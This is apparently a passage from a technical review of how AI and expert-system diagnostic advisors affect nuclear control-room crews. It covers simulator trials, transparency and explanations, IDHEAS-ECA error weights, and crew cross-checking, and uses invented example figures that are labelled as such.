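In the first study, two crews dealt with a loss of letdown, the flow of coolant that the plant continuously draws off for cleaning. They did so with analog boards, with a digital interface, and with a digital interface that included the support system. The second study had one crew of three and connected PRO-AID to the simulator so that it diagnosed the faults live. Two of its scenarios produced times:

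| Fault | PRO-AID | Plant alarms | Crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small leak in the letdown line | Detected it within 18 seconds, but couldn't find the exact spot or tell a break from a blockage | First reached their limits after 26 minutes | Found the early warning useful |
| Leaking seal on a reactor coolant pump | Detected it within a few seconds | None; the leak was too small | Diagnosed it within 2 minutes |

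The difference of almost 26 minutes in the first row is between PRO-AID and the alarms. Ulrich and colleagues didn't time an unaided crew in this scenario, and an attentive operator might have noticed the falling letdown flow before any alarm. The gain would also be smaller in a large tube rupture, which sets off alarms much sooner.

PRO-AID did not pinpoint the leak, but this had little effect on its advice. It recommended the loss-of-letdown procedure, so the crew could isolate the line without knowing exactly where the damage was. In a steam generator tube rupture, the same uncertainty about location could leave a crew unable to choose which generator to isolate.

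Because there were so few crews, Ulrich and colleagues didn't calculate error rates and relied on interviews and on operators thinking aloud. The feedback was mostly positive. Operators wanted to see how PRO-AID reached its diagnosis so they could check it, and asked for a list of past faults to help them judge new ones. The studies are good evidence that licensed operators would accept such a system, but they don't show whether it prevents wrong diagnoses.

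### When the advice is wrong or missing

Ulrich and colleagues describe no scenario in which a crew received a wrong diagnosis, but the operators raised the possibility. They worried that a highlighted component would hold their attention while the real fault was elsewhere. A mild version of this problem occurred even when the letdown leak was correctly diagnosed. The display highlighted the suspect components, but the operators thought it should have directed them to the reduced flow.

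As precautions, the designers let operators dismiss a warning and had the turbine display mark the suspect component on a diagram of the whole system, where operators could compare it with nearby readings. These features might help a crew reject a wrong diagnosis, but testing this would require a trial with wrong diagnoses.

Another feature of the turbine display could make errors harder to catch. When the software classified a sensor as faulty, it replaced the reading with its own estimate and displayed a message saying so. If a similar system misclassified generator B's high radiation reading as a sensor fault, it would replace the best evidence of the rupture with a normal value, and a crew that missed the message would have no reason to doubt the display.

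Missing advice isn't always obvious either. The turbine display showed a zero in a blue box when it detected no faults. Operators liked having the panel always visible because they could see that the system was working. But the display would also show a zero if the system had missed a fault. A crew would probably notice a blank screen and rely on its instruments, whereas a zero could reassure the crew that nothing was wrong. Trials of missing advice should therefore include both blank screens and false zeros.

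In Taylor and colleagues' AP1000 study, operators checked the procedure software's evaluations of procedure steps but still missed some errors. This remains the closest evidence from the nuclear field on wrong software output, although the software didn't diagnose accidents.

The closest evidence from another field comes from nursing. Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) describes an experiment by Mike Rayo, Dane Morey and colleagues in which more than 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses used three AI tools on ten historical patient cases. Accurate recommendations improved the participants' performance and misleading ones made it worse. Explanations of the AI's output didn't consistently make up for the harm.

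Rayo, Morey and colleagues conclude that developers should test people and AI together, with AI performance ranging from strong to weak. By that standard, a control room trial with only correct advice would overstate the benefit. Incorrect advice would probably harm a reactor crew's performance too, but the size of the harm may differ because the crew has written procedures, several people to check the answer, and the option of asking for another reading.

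*Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness* reports a more hopeful result, also from outside the control room. Participants made a high-stakes decision with help from a recommender system whose reliability the researchers varied. Giving them relevant information that the system had used improved their performance and reduced overreliance. They could also tell when to trust its recommendations.

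Control room screens already show crews many of the readings that a diagnosis aid would use. This should help crews notice when the aid makes a wrong diagnosis from correct readings. It would help less when a failed sensor sends the same wrong reading to both the aid and the screens.

### Calculated risks and a mock safety case

Some work on AI advice calculates the human contribution to risk without measuring whether the advice helps. In *NuHF Claw*, the neural network's diagnosis leads to a proposed action that must pass a "safety gate". The gate combines an estimate of workload, confusion and time needed, taken from a simulated operator, with an HEP that a language model derives using IDHEAS. If the combined risk is high, the system may only suggest the action and must wait for a person to approve it.

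Both estimates describe how hard the task is for the operator but leave out the probability that the neural network has misdiagnosed the accident. A calm operator with plenty of time could therefore get a low risk score even if the diagnosis is wrong. CREAM had the same weakness with advice that a crew accepts.

The human part of the study involved either three or six graduate students, as the paper gives both numbers. Six is more likely, because each student spent 20 to 40 minutes on the simulator and the total was about three hours. They carried out a reactor shutdown without leaving out any steps, using a checking card on which they circled each action before performing it and crossed it off afterwards.

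The researchers compared the simulated operator's task times and workload with the participants' and reported close agreement. They didn't compare people with and without the system's advice or give anyone a wrong diagnosis. According to the abstract, the experiment showed that the system can constrain unsafe recommendations, but the results contain no example of one that it stopped.

Hildebrandt's *Report 5* includes a sensitivity analysis with invented values, in which the AI's reliability and the operators' automation bias contributed most to the uncertainty. This result is a reasonable guide to what researchers should measure first, though the ranking depends on the ranges the analyst assumed. Hildebrandt also notes that SPAR-H can adjust an HEP for an earlier human action but cannot combine that action, the AI's recommendation and the operator's response.

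According to OECD NEA's *AI in nuclear operations*, about 30 regulators, plant licensees, vendors and technologists met in Toronto in October 2025 for a mock safety case on anomaly detection, part of the Nuclear Energy Agency's RegLab project. They examined arguments for the safety of a hypothetical system but didn't test operators using it.

According to OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, participants wanted AI systems to give measurable, auditable reasons for their output, and developers to show that the training data represented the plant. The next steps they recommended included standards for testing AI, clearer limits on its use, and more training for developers and users.

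Nuclear News also reports a suggestion to set tight boundaries that stop an AI application from working outside the conditions it was trained on. Outside those conditions, the crew would get no answer instead of a possibly wrong one, which is safer if the crew can still diagnose the accident without help. A crew that has relied on the application for years may be slower to do so than one that never had it, so a safety case for the boundary should include crews who lose the application partway through an accident.

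### The gap in the nuclear data

Hildebrandt's statement that the nuclear field had no data from AI evaluations in April 2026 is a little too strong if "AI" includes expert systems and programs like PRO-AID, because the students and the Idaho crews provided data on those. For AI advisors in the strict sense, the statement seems right on the point that matters to an HRA analyst, since the studies above don't provide an HEP for crews whose advisor gives right advice, wrong advice or none.

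Later work has not clearly changed this. At a July 2026 conference, Cho and Lee had yet to evaluate their display with operators, but planned to measure situation awareness, response time and diagnostic accuracy. At the same conference, Bye still treated operators' trust in a language model's diagnosis as an open question. Xiao and colleagues counted errors in their 2026 study of parameter checks, but the participants worked without AI advice.

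The missing numbers differ greatly in how hard they are to obtain. Suppose 10% of unaided crews misdiagnose a difficult accident. The table shows roughly how many crews each group would need for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level, with each crew tested once:

| Effect of the advice | Crews per group |
|---|---|
| Correct advice lowers the error probability from 10% to 3% | 190 |
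| Wrong advice raises it from 10% to 40% | 30 |

Demonstrating a benefit of that size with licensed crews would be very expensive, which may be one reason some of the evidence comes from students. Three crews are too few to detect even a large harm. If all three Idaho crews had received a wrong diagnosis and rejected it, the 95% upper confidence limit on the probability that a crew would follow a wrong diagnosis would still have been 63%.

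Bye suggests what he calls a "wild idea" that could supply some of the data. A support system would mix good and bad advice at random, so that operators had to stay active and question it. This would add a hazard in a working control room, but in a training simulator it would come close to the experiment that analysts need, if instructors recorded the results. Each crew's response to the system's first wrong diagnosis would be the most useful result, because a crew that has just caught one error will probably check the system's next diagnosis more carefully.

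## Automation transparency as a performance-influencing factor

The operators who tried PRO-AID in Idaho wanted to see how it reached its diagnosis. Human factors researchers use the term "transparency" for how well operators can tell what an automated system is doing, why, and what it will do next. If transparency changes how often crews make errors, it is a performance-influencing factor (PIF), and an analyst needs to know how much it raises or lowers the error rate.

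Three related terms are easy to confuse with it. The last column applies each one to the tube rupture:

| Term | Meaning | In the tube rupture |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | How much of the system's activity and reasoning the operator can see | The panel shows that the diagnosis depends mainly on the radiation monitors |
| Explainability | Whether someone can give reasons for a particular output | A second program can work out which readings mattered most |
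| Trustworthiness | How far the system's performance justifies relying on it | The advisor names the right generator in 91 of 100 simulated ruptures |
| Trust | The operator's attitude to the system | The supervisor will isolate a generator on the advisor's word |

Bye notes that engineers often say "trust" when they mean trustworthiness. The difference matters because a designer can change one without the other. For example, a new explanation panel makes the advisor more transparent and may raise operators' trust, but it doesn't change how often the advisor identifies the wrong generator.

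Explainability comes from computer science. Developers can build a model simple enough for people to follow, such as PRO-AID's balance equations, or build an opaque one, such as a neural network, and explain its outputs afterwards. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) points out that the techniques for explaining opaque models were originally meant for developers, who have more time than a control room crew.

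### Seeing into and seeing through

Skraaning and colleagues found that different fields use "transparency" for opposite things. In human factors, it means that the operator can see the automation's goals, activities and performance. In fields such as remote operation, it means that the operator sees through the automation to the task, as if the technology weren't there. To avoid confusion, they suggest calling the first kind "apparency".

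The flight control software on the Boeing 737 MAX is an example of seeing-through design. The software pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated too steep a climb. Boeing assumed it would work reliably in the background and left it out of the pilots' transition training and the flight manual. In two fatal crashes, a faulty sensor activated the software, and the pilots struggled against a system they couldn't see or understand.

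Hidden automation can also be the right choice. Electronic stability control in cars corrects skids without showing the driver what it is doing, and Skraaning and colleagues see little reason to change that. An AI advisor can't be hidden, since the operator has to decide whether to accept its advice.

One proposal for opaque systems is "attainable comprehension", in which operators get a simplified rationale for the output. Such a system is called a translucent box, between a glass box, which operators can see into fully, and a black box, which they can't see into at all. The paper proposing this approach reports finding no established design method for it.

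Bye applies the distinction to AI but defines seeing-through transparency differently, as explaining the function or use of the automation, including the reasons for its conclusions. Bye thinks this might be achievable for AI but doesn't expect anyone to explain an AI system's inner workings to its user. In Skraaning and colleagues' terms, Bye's definition is closer to attainable comprehension than to seeing through. If an analyst asks whether an advisor has "seeing-through transparency", a designer who hid everything and one who displayed the reasons could therefore both answer yes.

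### Evidence from simulators

The main nuclear evidence comes from experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson (2021) in the Halden simulator. Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2024), in *Human errors and influencing factors in digital control rooms*, report that transparency improved human performance in these experiments when the automation controlled individual components, but not when an automated agent controlled the system as a whole. They add that operators can become distracted or rely too much on the automation's feedback, and so miss deviations in the plant.

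Skraaning and colleagues cite the same work for a 2009 Halden experiment in which showing operators the workings of the automation overloaded them and distracted them from their main tasks.

The contrast between components and agents is plausible. A display can show what a valve controller is doing by giving the setpoint and the valve position. For an agent that coordinates many components, the display has to show more, and operators trying to understand the agent have less attention for the plant. An AI advisor resembles the agent in this respect, but it only gives advice, so the Halden result is a reason for doubt and does not measure the advisor's effect.

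Military research has had similarly mixed results. The best-known design model there, Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency, calls for showing the system's goals, then its reasoning, then the outcomes it predicts. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the attempts to validate it:

- **Task performance** sometimes improved as predicted and sometimes didn't.
- **Workload** effects were mostly weak or not significant.
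- **Trust** rose convincingly in some experiments, but only in parts of the data in another.
- **Situation awareness** improved slightly in one experiment and not at all in another.

They concluded that it was too early to call the model validated, partly because researchers display different information for the same level of the model. Two experiments on "high transparency" may therefore have tested different things.

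Later reviews are more favourable. Cheng and colleagues describe van de Merwe and colleagues' synthesis of 17 experiments, which found that higher transparency generally improved trust and situation awareness without much extra workload. In a meta-analysis, Sargent and colleagues also found faster responses, but they warned that added workload could make people less effective when the automation fails, which is when a PRA relies on the crew to perform well.

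In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice*, participants managed uninhabited vehicles by agreeing or disagreeing with automated advice. Higher transparency made their use of the advice more accurate and their decisions faster. When their trust was inappropriate, some participants also received feedback telling them to take their time and check the display. The feedback did not improve accuracy, which is discouraging for plans to manage automation bias with on-screen reminders.

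*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) separated the recommendation from the information behind it. The information improved performance only when a recommendation came with it. If this holds in a control room, showing operators an advisor's evidence without its diagnosis would not improve their performance, even though that design might seem safer.

### The factor in IDHEAS-ECA

IDHEAS-ECA already has a PIF called "system and I&C transparency to personnel", where I&C stands for instrumentation and control. It covers the design logic of plant systems: people who don't understand how a system works, or how it depends on others, can make errors in unusual situations. The NRC gives four attributes, each with weights that multiply the HEP for a failure mode:

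| Attribute | Detection | Understanding | Decisionmaking | Action execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't behave as intended under special conditions | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Doesn't reset as intended | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 10 |
| Too complex or opaque for people to predict | n/a | 2 | n/a | n/a |
| Failure modes not transparent | n/a | 2 | n/a | n/a |

Seven of the ten weights are 1.1, the placeholder the NRC uses where the literature contains qualitative evidence of harm but no numbers. The first two attributes mainly concern malfunctions. Only the last two describe what people can understand, and each doubles the HEP for a failure of understanding.

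A doubling seems small for automation that people can't understand at all. An analyst applying the last attribute to the 737 MAX would have doubled the estimated chance that the pilots misunderstood the situation. Elsewhere in IDHEAS-ECA, the NRC gives much larger weights to closely related problems. The weight for understanding is 15 if operators stop collecting data too soon because of poor training on how a system fails, and 30 if the procedure doesn't tell them to seek confirmation when data may mislead. With a starting HEP of 0.01, an opaque advisor raises the HEP to 0.02, while a procedure that doesn't tell the crew to check a misleading advisor raises it to 0.3.

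An analyst could easily give the transparency factor no weight. For actions in the main control room, the NRC's worksheet includes ready-made wording that assigns "no impact" because training should make the systems transparent to operators. This is reasonable for pumps and valves. With a neural network, training can teach operators about the mistakes developers have already found, but it can't make the remaining ones predictable.

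The factor also leaves out several things that matter for AI advice:

- Opacity has no effect on decisionmaking. An analyst who followed Hildebrandt in treating automation bias as a decisionmaking failure couldn't use either of the last two attributes.
- No weight is below 1, so the analyst can penalize an opaque advisor but can't reward an unusually clear one.
- None of the attributes covers an explanation that is clear and wrong.

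The third omission is the most serious. Suppose a designer adds fluent explanations to an opaque advisor. The analyst then lowers the weight for understanding from 2 to 1, which halves the HEP. If the explanations also persuade crews to accept wrong diagnoses, the HEP should have risen for cases where the advice is wrong.

### Level of automation and trust as further factors

Cheng and colleagues argue that HRA methods don't account well enough for the characteristics of automation. They focus on two of these characteristics, transparency and the level of automation, and draw on research into automated cars and ships. They measure the level on Sheridan and colleagues' ten-point scale. At level 3 the computer narrows the options to a few, at level 4 it suggests one, and at level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves. AIDAA's list of candidate procedures would be at level 3,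 and an advisor that names one generator would be at level 4.

Operators can take over from automation in two ways. In a passive takeover, the system detects that it can't handle the situation and alerts the operator. In a proactive takeover, the system doesn't detect its failure, so the operator has to notice the problem first. Studies of vehicles and ships linked higher levels of automation to more failures in both kinds of takeover.

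A diagnostic advisor that displays "no diagnosis" prompts a passive takeover. If it instead names the wrong generator without indicating uncertainty, the takeover must be proactive, and the operator has to find the error without an alarm. An analyst would need separate human error probabilities (HEPs) for the two cases, because in the first the crew knows it has to diagnose the accident itself.

Cheng and colleagues suggest also adding trust and situation awareness to the PIF sets once researchers can measure them in digital control rooms. They note that existing methods mostly consider trust within teams and organizations. The nearest equivalent they found is in the Phoenix method, which has a factor for the crew's confidence in its information.

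Cheng and colleagues make a good case for including level of automation, since designers decide it in advance and analysts can look it up. Trust is harder to justify as a separate factor. If transparency raises trust, and trust makes a crew check less, an analyst who rates both transparency and trust counts one effect twice. It would be safer to rate the features that produce trust, such as the advisor's record and its display, and to use measurements of trust to check those ratings. Cheng and colleagues don't discuss the IDHEAS transparency factor, which already covers part of what they propose, and they give no weights of their own.

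### Spacecraft faults diagnosed with an AI agent

Experiments on spacecraft faults resemble control-room work more closely than most other experiments do, because participants diagnose a technical system with an AI agent's help. In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 30 people to an agent with high, medium or low accuracy. Each person completed one session with explanations and one without. The researchers counted correct diagnoses, timed them, and used questionnaires to measure trust, workload, situation awareness and confidence.

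Performance, trust, situation awareness and confidence were higher with explanations. The agent's accuracy affected performance, workload and confidence, but had no significant effect on trust. Participants apparently trusted the worst agent almost as much as the best one, which is consistent with miscalibrated trust.

The second finding is less certain than the first. All 30 participants tried both explanation conditions, so the study could compare each person's results across the two. The accuracy comparison was between groups of about ten. Two groups of that size have an 80% chance of revealing a difference only if it is very large, around 1.3 standard deviations, so the study could have missed a moderate effect on trust.

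*Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomized experiment that compared two kinds of explanation from an agent called Daphne. The basic version described the likelihood of each diagnosis in words, while the advanced version gave numbers and a detailed justification. Each participant used both, on a balanced mix of faults with high and low diagnostic uncertainty. High uncertainty worsened results on every measure, and the advanced explanations helped performance most in those cases.

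This is encouraging for an advisor that shows 0.55 for generator B and 0.45 for A, because the crew can see that it needs more evidence. The advanced version added both numbers and justifications, so a designer can't determine from the experiment which of the two to include. The experiment also has little bearing on an advisor that shows 0.91 for the wrong generator, because that display indicates low uncertainty and doesn't prompt the crew to look further.

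### Persuasive explanations of wrong answers

In August 2026, Digital Health Insights reported on medical research in which people diagnosed disease from images with AI help. When the AI was right, explanations written by a language model improved accuracy by 13.4%, more than the answer alone did. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1% with the explanations and by 14.6% with the answer alone. The explanations often made people more confident, whether the AI was right or wrong.

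HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, apparently about the same research, adds that clinicians resisted wrong advice better and did best when they saw only the AI's prediction. An earlier experiment with 28 clinicians, *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), also found that more explanation didn't always improve trust or diagnosis.

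These results are compatible with the spacecraft findings because Dutta and colleagues' 2025 performance measure combined all the faults in a session, so improvements from correct advice could have hidden worse performance when the advice was wrong. Reactor operators can check an explanation against live instruments, but an explanation can report the readings accurately and still support the wrong conclusion. For example, if generator B's monitor has failed, the statement "Generator A has the highest steam-line radiation" can match the readings even when B's radiation is higher.

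People also relied more on the AI when they saw an explanation before forming their own view. HospiMedica reports a suggestion that users be required to commit to a first hypothesis before the AI's output appears. In a control room, the supervisor might have to enter a suspected generator before the advisor's panel opened. This would preserve an independent diagnosis, but it would delay help for a crew that had no idea what was wrong. Testing would be needed to determine whether the benefit justified the delay.

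Confidence values can mislead in the same way when they are too high because the system was trained on an unrealistic mix of accidents. A crew that looked for independent evidence only when confidence was below 0.90 would then accept more wrong diagnoses. An analyst should therefore credit a confidence display only when calibration data are available for the accidents in question.

### Whether the experiments could supply a weight

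An IDHEAS weight is the error rate with the bad feature divided by the error rate without it. The Halden and military studies largely measured task performance, workload and situation awareness. A crew with a lower awareness score might still isolate the right generator, so an analyst can't convert the scores into HEPs. The NRC uses a placeholder weight of 1.2 when performance data show harm but can't be converted into error rates.

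If the drops reported in the medical figures are in percentage points, and people working alone are right 80% of the time (an assumed figure), people given wrong advice err in 34.6% of cases when they see only the answer and 41.1% when they also see an explanation. The rough ratio of 1.19 is almost the same as the placeholder, but it applies to having an explanation, whereas the IDHEAS factor raises the estimated error probability when an explanation is missing.

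A single weight would hide this reversal. The HEPs below are invented, for an advisor that is wrong 9% of the time:

| | Right advice | Wrong advice | Overall HEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.054 |
| Answer with explanation | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.054 |

The explanation halves the error rate when the advice is right, raises it by a quarter when the advice is wrong, and leaves the total unchanged. A researcher who measured only the total would conclude that transparency has no effect. With a more accurate advisor, the explanation would reduce the overall HEP, and with a less accurate one it would raise it. Analysts therefore have to set the transparency weight, like the CREAM ratings, separately for right and wrong advice, and the weight for wrong advice may be below 1 for an opaque system.

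Getting those weights from licensed crews would be very difficult. Researchers would need about 390 crews in each group to distinguish an HEP of 0.40 from one of 0.50 with 80% power. Students could supply more data, but their results might not apply to licensed operators.

### The time an explanation takes

Reading also uses up time that a crew may not have. At 200 words a minute, a 300-word explanation takes a minute and a half, and longer if the supervisor reads it aloud. IDHEAS-ECA can account for this because it calculates two probabilities. The first, Pc, covers cognitive failures when there is enough time. The second, Pt, is the probability that the action takes longer than the time available. The overall HEP is

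1 − (1 − Pc) × (1 − Pt).

Suppose an explanation cuts Pc from 0.10 to 0.05 but adds 1.5 minutes to the response. In one accident the crew has an average of 15 minutes to spare, and in another it has 6. The spare time follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 minutes in both. (All these figures are invented.)

| Average spare time | Explanation | Pc | Pt | Overall HEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
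| 15 minutes | No | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 15 minutes | Yes | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.05 |
| 6 minutes | No | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 6 minutes | Yes | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

The same explanation halves the HEP when the crew has plenty of time and slightly raises it when time is short. The result would differ if the explanation saved the crew from searching several displays, as the faster decisions in the uninhabited-vehicle experiment suggest it might. An analyst should therefore time crews with and without the explanation instead of adding the reading time to the old time estimate.

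Designers can also reduce how much crews have to read during an accident. Crews could study the advisor's known mistakes in training, so that in an emergency the panel needs to show only the diagnosis and the few readings it is based on.

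## Crew coordination and cross-checking with shared displays

An operator who accepts a wrong diagnosis from an AI advisor still has colleagues who might object. According to the NRC's review of research on cognition, an operating US plant must have at least three people in the control room: a senior operator who directs the work, a reactor operator, and an operator who runs the rest of the plant. Most crews also include a shift supervisor and a shift technical advisor, an engineer who assesses the plant without working the controls.

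Colleagues are a useful check only if they look at the evidence themselves. A shared display can help them do so, but it can also show the whole crew the same wrong conclusion.

### Checks in an analog control room

Suppose the crew has to close generator B's isolation valve from an analog panel. The senior operator reads the step aloud. Another operator repeats it, walks to the panel and reaches for the switch. A colleague can hear whether the operator repeated the right letter and see whether the operator's hand is on the right switch.

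| Practice | Error it can expose | What changes in a digital room |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the procedure aloud | A skipped step, or a procedure that doesn't fit the accident | The senior operator can work through steps silently, with the data on the same screen |
| Repeating an instruction back | A misheard instruction | Works as before, but the senior operator needs to ask fewer questions |
| Watching a colleague's hand | A wrong switch | Colleagues see someone using a mouse, but not which valve they have selected |
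| Review by a supervisor or shift technical advisor | A wrong diagnosis | The reviewer can call up more data, but may read the same software output as the crew |

Crews also stop to check their diagnosis. The NRC describes "hold-points" before major decisions, such as moving to a new procedure. The supervisor announces what they think is happening and what they have decided, then asks for agreement or objections.

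These checks can fail in three ways, according to a classification by Sasou and Reason that the NRC summarizes. The team may not notice an error, someone may notice it but say nothing, or the person who made it may not change their mind. Excessive professional courtesy is one reason people stay silent. IDHEAS has no separate failure mode for any of these, because its fifth mode covers only coordination between teams.

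### Screens and the large display

Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *Study on Analysis Method of Operator's Errors of Situation Awareness*, describe a "keyhole effect" in digital control rooms. A screen shows operators only a little of the data at a time, whereas a wall of panels gives them an overview of the plant.

A large shared display restores part of the overview. Operators who look at it see the same levels and pressures, which gives them a common starting point for discussion. But it shows only what its designers chose to include, and it doesn't usually show which screen a colleague has open or which valve they are about to close.

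Xing and Chang conclude that with soft controls, peer checking is "either lost or less effective". They base this on the two equipment cases discussed earlier, neither of which involved crews controlling a reactor. The Korean simulator data are consistent with this conclusion, since crews corrected a much smaller share of their execution errors in the digital control room.

Being unable to see a colleague's hand is probably only part of the explanation, because most of the execution errors in the digital room were omissions, which involve no wrong movement to see. In an analog room, though, a colleague might still have noticed that nobody had walked to the panel.

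Kim and Shin explain in *Verbal Communication in the APR1400 Advanced Control Room* that the senior operator in this room can get any information from their own workstation instead of asking the other operators. This removes another check, because each question had made a second person look at an instrument.

### What crews say to each other

The NRC's *Integrating Digital and Conventional Human-System Interfaces* (2002) describes crews from the Beznau plant in Switzerland during their first simulator training with computer-based emergency procedures, a new alarm system and graphic displays. Observations and interviews suggested that the new systems reduced workload, and the crews received them well.

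The utility also changed how its crews worked. After a reactor shutdown, the supervisor followed the procedure using data on the procedure screen. Meanwhile, the other operators assessed the plant from the alarms and graphics without waiting for instructions. The crew therefore had two views of the accident from partly different sources, which could help it catch a wrong diagnosis.

The benefit depends on the operators telling each other what they find. With paper procedures, the supervisor had to talk to the crew to get the readings, and the new system removed that need. The NRC notes that effective teams sometimes talk less than ineffective ones, so less talking doesn't necessarily mean the crew is working less well. It says the gain in reliability is possible but needs more research.

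Kim, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of communication quality on team performance*, counted what nine Korean crews said during a tube rupture. Each five-person crew worked in a full-scope simulator of the APR1400's digital control room. The researchers classified how the supervisor completed the tasks in the procedure:

| Form | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way | The supervisor asks or orders, and an operator replies | 55% |
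| Self-confirmation | The supervisor checks the data alone | 23% |
| Three-way | The supervisor also confirms the operator's reply | 18% |
| One-way | The supervisor speaks and nobody replies | 4% |

In almost a quarter of cases, the supervisor did not need anyone else to look at the plant data. Faster forms of communication were more common than the three-way communication that Korean crews are supposed to prefer in an emergency.

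Crews that used more three-way communication committed fewer unsafe acts (errors that could harm plant safety) per procedure step. In one case, the supervisor asked whether the control rods were fully inserted, and the operator said yes, although three were not. The supervisor accepted the answer, and the crew skipped the step that adds boric acid to keep the reactor shut down.

A third remark confirming the answer would have helped only if it had made someone check again. Kim and colleagues also found an unsafe act after a three-way exchange, and suspected that the supervisor had confirmed the answer out of habit.

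Nine crews are also too few to establish the cause. A careful crew might repeat its instructions and, for other reasons, make fewer errors. The study found no effect of operating experience or experience in digital rooms, but it could have missed a moderate one. With nine crews, a correlation has to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant. The study had no analog comparison group either.

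Evidence on whether digital control rooms speed up diagnosis is mixed. *Some Empirical Insights on Diagnostic Performance of the Operating Crew* reports that crews diagnosed the accident somewhat faster in a computer-based room than in a conventional one when it had an obvious symptom. In the larger Korean data set, digital crews took longer than analog crews to finish the diagnostic procedure. A fast diagnosis could mean that the displays were clear or that nobody checked it, so analysts need to know what the crew did during the diagnosis.

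### The checks already in the IDHEAS numbers

The lowest error probabilities in IDHEAS-ECA already include credit for checking, because the NRC assumes they are the best that a crew with peer checking and supervision can achieve. The other base values and the weights also come from data on people who verified their own work or had a colleague check it.

If the crew loses that check, the analyst can apply a weight for missing or ineffective peer checking:

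| Function | Lowest HEP | Weight for lost peer checking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.0001 | 10 | 0.001 |
| Understanding | 0.001 | 1.1 | 0.0011 |
| Decisionmaking | 0.001 | 1.1 | 0.0011 |
| Action execution | 0.0001 | 10 | 0.001 |

Taken literally, these weights mean that peer checking prevents nine in ten errors in reading an instrument but only one in eleven errors in understanding the accident. The second figure comes from a weight of 1.1, which is a placeholder, not a measured value. An analyst who suspects that an AI advisor has displaced the crew's independent diagnosis can therefore use this weight to raise the HEP for understanding by only 10%.

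Analysts can also easily penalize one lost check several times, because the tables have separate entries for a lack of self- or cross-verification, a lack of peer checking, and staffing that leaves nobody to do the checking. IDHEAS adds the increases from different weights, so two weights of 10 multiply the HEP by 1 + 9 + 9 = 19.

The opposite mistake is to credit a check twice. IDHEAS lets the analyst divide an HEP by a recovery factor if the crew could notice and correct the error. For this credit, the NRC requires a way back to the correct action, a cue that reveals the error, a crew member responsible for watching for it, and enough time. The NRC also warns that a recovery factor may duplicate checking already included in the base values.

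Suppose software compares the valve an operator selects with the one named in the procedure and catches a hypothetical 80% of wrong selections. The weight of 10 for peer checking implies that it catches 90%.

| Who checks | Calculation | Error probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| A colleague | 0.001 × 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Software, after colleagues stop checking | 0.001 × 0.2 | 0.0002 |
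| Both, independently | 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.2 | 0.00002 |

An analyst who takes an error probability of 0.0001 from the IDHEAS tables and applies a recovery factor of 5 for the software gets 0.00002. If colleagues have stopped checking because the software does it, the correct probability is 0.0002, which is ten times the analyst's estimate and twice the probability without the software.

Even when both checks remain, they may not be independent. The NRC says there are no truly independent opportunities to correct an error. Valve-checking software comes fairly close to independence because it can compare the operator's selection with the written procedure. An AI advisor that confirms a diagnosis using the same failed radiation monitor as the crew adds very little.

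Before choosing a recovery factor, the analyst should watch crews use the system and count how often a second person still looks at the instruments. The plant's written policy on peer checking is not enough evidence, since the Korean crews often used shorter forms of communication than the recommended one.

### Agreement after everyone has seen the advice

Sasou and Reason have a category for errors that several team members share because their information is wrong or missing. A wrong recommendation on the large display could easily cause such an error. The false valve indication at Three Mile Island had a similar effect on the crew.

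Suppose an advisor names one of two steam generators and is right 91% of the time. Each of three operators would be right 80% of the time without help. An operator who sees the advice first follows it 70% of the time and otherwise makes an independent diagnosis. Anyone who disagrees with the advice says so. Suppose also that the advisor and the operators make their mistakes independently. These numbers are invented.

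| Result | Everyone sees the advice first | One operator sees it first | Everyone diagnoses first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone objects to right advice | 17% | 40% | 49% |
| Someone objects to wrong advice | 56% | 97% | 99% |
| Advice is right, given that nobody objects | 95% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

In the first column, agreement from three people raises the probability that the advisor is right from 91% to only 95%. A supervisor who hears all three agree could easily think the evidence is much stronger than that.

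Independent diagnosis can delay the crew's response. In the last column, someone objects to correct advice about half the time, and the crew has to resolve the disagreement while water fills the ruptured generator. Real operators would also share some mistakes, because they have similar training and read the same instruments. If a failed monitor misled all of them, diagnosing first would help much less than the table suggests.

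### Who should see the advice, and when

Showing the advice to everyone is simplest and lets any operator compare it with the part of the plant they know best. The Idaho trials of PRO-AID suggest that licensed operators would accept this arrangement, but they don't provide evidence that operators would catch a wrong diagnosis.

Giving the advice to one person keeps the others' views separate, provided that person doesn't announce it immediately. The Beznau crews are the nearest example, since the supervisor and the other operators used partly different sources. But they had no AI advisor, and the study doesn't establish how many errors the arrangement prevented.

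If the supervisor receives the support system's advice and announces it as a diagnosis, a junior operator who disagrees has to contradict both the software and the supervisor. The advice could instead go to the shift technical advisor, who would compare it with the crew's diagnosis and speak up if they differ. This adds a check on the crew's diagnosis, but the advisor's own review is no longer fully independent once they have read the recommendation.

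The third option is to reveal the advice only after the crew has stated its own diagnosis. The medical research on AI explanations supports this option, but its participants read images individually and did not have to work as a crew or follow a changing plant. A crew that has stated a wrong diagnosis aloud might also defend it against correct advice.

The hold-point before a new procedure would be a natural place to try this. The supervisor would announce the crew's diagnosis, and then the advisor's panel would open. If the two diagnoses differed, one operator could look for evidence from a different instrument, for example by getting a field reading at generator B's steam line. The panel should open earlier if the crew has no diagnosis or is running out of time.

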